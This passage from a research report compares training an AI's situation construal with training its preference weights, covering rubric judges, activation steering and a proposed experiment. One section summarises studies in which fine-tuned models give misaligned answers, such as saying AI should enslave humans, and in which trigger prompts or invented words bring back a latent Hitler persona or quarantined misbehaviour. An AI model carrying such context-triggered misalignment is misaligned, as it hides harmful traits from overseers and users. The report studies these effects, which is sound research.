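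Kawabata and Sugawara then trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them. For each pair of answers, they generated 16 rubrics and kept the one that moved a judge furthest towards the answer people preferred and the one that moved it furthest away. They trained the writer to produce rubrics like the first and the judge to ignore rubrics like the second. Compared with judges trained on the same preferences without rubrics, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen. Models trained on the judges' verdicts also improved. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, their length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 25.0% for Tulu and from 38.2% to 40.9% for Qwen.

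*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) comes close to training the two parts of Dietrich and List's theory. Its method extracts criteria from pairs of answers, learns a selector that selects which criteria apply to each prompt, and gives each criterion a weight that is the same for every prompt. The selector acts as a salience function, and the fixed weights act as the preference ranking. On RubricBench, the method narrowed the gap to human criteria from 24.1 points to 0.3. But it learns the selector and the weights together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

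People can also say why they preferred something. Suppose a person always picks the robot that lifts a large red box over the one that lifts a small blue box. A reward model can't tell whether size or colour mattered to her unless she adds, "because it picks up the large box". Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, turn this reason into a direction ψ in the space where the model represents each attempt. They then split the representation φ of an attempt into a part along that direction and a remainder:

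φ = ((φ · ψ) / ‖ψ‖²) · ψ + remainder

Training makes the part along ψ account for the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both attempts' rewards. The method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed, such as when the large box is blue.

The model learns which feature to rely on from the stated reason, and how strongly to rely on it from the comparisons. Stated reasons therefore mainly affect salience, but this approach depends on people reporting their reasons correctly, which the Norwegian doctors did not always do. People may also have had reasons they didn't give, and the stricter version would assume that those played no part.

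### Editing the model's activations

Seojin Hwang and colleagues, who built the FRAGILE benchmark of reframed decisions, tried to make decisions less sensitive to framing by changing the models' activations directly. In their method, VALIGN, they first prompt a model with a question about what values it bases its decisions on, and take a "value direction", w, from the activations at a layer roughly two thirds of the way through. They then compare activations with and without frames that change the time horizon or the vividness of an option, and find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which the activations differ most.

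When the model has to make a decision, VALIGN adds a prompt telling it to step back from how the situation is presented and let its core values guide it. It also pushes the activations h towards the value direction and removes whatever lies along the four framing directions:

h* = h + α · w

h′ = h* − Σᵢ (h* · vᵢ) · vᵢ

The average flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral-7B and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

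Hwang and colleagues tried three simpler fixes: instructing the models to be objective, asking them to reason before deciding, and steering their activations with an existing method. All three increased the flip rate, in several cases to more than 50%. A model choosing at random between two options would change its decision half the time, so these fixes may have made the models erratic rather than more sensitive to frames.

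Hwang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with one component of VALIGN removed at a time. The table gives the flip rate for each kind of frame.

| Version | Value-laden narration | Time frame | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Full VALIGN | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Without the prompt | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| Without the push towards values | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
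| Without removing framing directions | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |

Removing the framing directions helped only against the time and vividness frames, from which those directions were derived, and the push towards values helped only against value-laden narration. VALIGN probably changes both salience and weights, but flip rates are not enough to determine how much it changes each, or whether each component corrects only one of them. A constant push in one direction can reduce flips by making decisions less close, as a larger weight on exposure does, without making the model notice anything more reliably. Removing the time directions could also make a model disregard time when it matters, such as when a town needs food this week.

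### Changing what a training example means

Training on the same behaviour can also teach a model different things, depending on what the user asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as saying AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Models almost never gave such answers when they were trained on a comparison dataset with the same code, in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

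On one reading, how a model construes an example determines which of its preference weights the training changes. The insecure code teaches disregard for users if the model construes it as sabotage, and helpfulness if the model construes it as teaching material. But the user's reason is a fact about the situation, so the two datasets differ in more than how the model construes them. Giving flawed code to someone who asked for it is a different act from slipping it to someone who didn't, and the datasets may have taught different preference weights because they showed different conduct.

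*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) builds on this result. A developer who has to train on flawed examples uses a prompt to request the unwanted trait during training, then removes the prompt afterward. In a toy version, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" answered in English capitals once the prompt was removed.

The paper suggests that the prompt makes the trait less surprising because the model already does much of what the examples show, so training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), with a different subtitle, supports this explanation. In four settings, prompts that drew out a behaviour more strongly before training tended to protect against it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. However, three prompts drew out a lot of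 sycophancy but gave little protection.

A less reassuring explanation is that the trait survives but appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models whose training data could lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. Some were inoculated with a prompt asking for responses that "a well-known 20th-century person might have given". Without a system prompt, these models never identified as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt restored, they did so 90% of the time, and close paraphrases had a similar effect. A different inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but some harmless-looking instructions, including one to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character, brought many of them back.

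Such a model resembles William, who is polite until he smells chocolate. Inoculation would then have changed the contexts in which the trait affects the model's decisions without removing the trait.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests how well the model understands those contexts. It uses an invented word to mark some training environments as quarantined. Later prompts that contained the word raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on situations like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on new ones. Prompts that mentioned a sandbox or a simulation raised it less. A model that understood quarantine should behave normally when told that it is not in quarantine, but negated prompts often still triggered the bad behaviour, though the strength of this effect varied greatly between training runs. The model seems to have learned to respond to the word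 more than to construe its situation correctly.

### What training does for people

Studies of human judgement have compared feedback about outcomes with feedback about cues. Outcome feedback gives a judge the true value after each estimate, much as a preference label gives a reward model the winning answer. Cue feedback describes how strongly each cue predicts the true value, or how heavily the judge has been relying on it. In 1973, Kenneth Hammond, David Summers and Donald Deane reported that outcome feedback could hinder people learning to combine several cues. A 1989 review by William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor concluded that the useful part of cue feedback is information about how the cues relate to the true value, and that telling people about their own weights added little.

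This resembles the result for rubrics, where a list of what matters helped models that already had plenty of verdicts to learn from. But in most of these studies the experimenter lists the cues in advance, so the feedback mainly teaches how much weight to give each cue. A doctor who learns to give fast breathing twice as much weight may still fail to notice it in half of her patients.

Research on aggressive children deals with construal more directly. Many of these children assume hostile intent behind an ambiguous action, such as a bump in a corridor. Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham (1993) randomly assigned aggressive and non-aggressive boys to a programme on judging other people's intentions, a comparison programme or no programme. Aggressive boys in the intentions programme became less likely to assume hostility, and their teachers rated them as less aggressive.

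Changing how a child reads a situation does not always change behaviour. Simone Haller and colleagues (2022) used a computer task to train young people with severe irritability to see ambiguous faces as happy instead of angry. The training changed how they read the faces, but it reduced their irritability no more than a sham version of the task did. They may not have applied what they learned about faces on a screen to real quarrels, or their irritability may have had other causes. A model could likewise learn to label exposure correctly and still send the file, so testing whether it can spot exposure is not enough.

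Kenneth Dodge and colleagues (2013) studied how Fast Track, a ten-year programme for children at high risk of antisocial behaviour, produced its effects. They followed 891 children from kindergarten and attributed about 27% of the programme's effect on later antisocial behaviour to three changes. The children assumed less hostility in others, thought of better ways to respond, and valued aggression less. In this report's terms, the programme changed their construal, the options that occurred to them, and their preference weights. However, it also included parent training and tutoring, and nobody randomly assigned children to training that targeted only one of the three changes.

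### A proposed experiment

Researchers could make the missing comparison more easily with language models, because they can train identical copies of one model in different ways. No one has reported the study proposed below.

Researchers would write several thousand cases like the customer file, each with one feature that should decide what to do. Every case would have two versions with the same facts. The cluttered version would scatter the features among emails, attachments and irrelevant details, and the listed version would state them in a few lines. One group of copies of the model would train only on spotting features, by reading cluttered cases and reporting which features were present, without ever choosing an action. A second group would train only on tradeoffs, by choosing actions in listed cases. A control group would do the same amount of unrelated training. Every copy would then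 choose actions in new cases of both kinds, with no hint about what to look for.

Suppose that before training, the model chooses correctly in 60% of listed cases and notices the deciding feature in 50% of cluttered ones. If it always chooses wrongly when it misses the feature, and weighs the feature as well as it does in listed cases when it notices it, it will get 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cluttered cases right. Dividing the cluttered score by the listed score then gives the share of cluttered cases in which it notices the feature.

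| Training and hypothesis | Listed cases right | Cluttered cases right | Cluttered ÷ listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Spotting only, separate targets | 60% | 54% | 0.9 |
| Tradeoffs only, separate targets | 90% | 45% | 0.5 |
| Tradeoffs only, if better weights also make the model look | 90% | 81% | 0.9 |
| Spotting only, if noticing also corrects the weights | 90% | 81% | 0.9 |

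Training on tradeoffs should improve the cluttered score even if the targets are separate, because better weights help whenever the model notices the feature. The ratio is therefore more informative than the cluttered score. If the targets are separate, training the model to spot features should raise the ratio without changing the listed score, and training on tradeoffs should raise the listed score without changing the ratio.

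If tradeoff training raised the ratio as much as spotting training did, developers could improve what a model notices by training its preference weights, and would not need to train construal separately for these features. If spotting training also improved the listed score, that would support something like McDowell's view that seeing a situation rightly brings the right concern with it. A small rise in the ratio after tradeoff training, such as from 0.5 to 0.6, would show that preference weights influence noticing but do not replace it. If every group, including the control group, improved on every measure, the experiment would provide no evidence about whether construal and preference weights are separate.

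The spotting exercise must not indicate which features are important, because that would teach preference weights. It should include questions about the weather and the file format as often as questions about home addresses. Both groups should practise reading neutral long documents and short lists, so that neither has an advantage from the format. Some test cases should contain no reason for caution, to detect a model that has learned to redact everything.

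Researchers should also test how well each group spots features when asked. If the spotting group reliably reported exposure but still sent the files, its training would have failed to transfer from reporting exposure to acting on it. That result would not count against treating situation construal and preference weights as separate targets.

The final test should include features that did not appear in either group's training, because training models to spot features would be of limited use if it worked only for those on the researchers' list.
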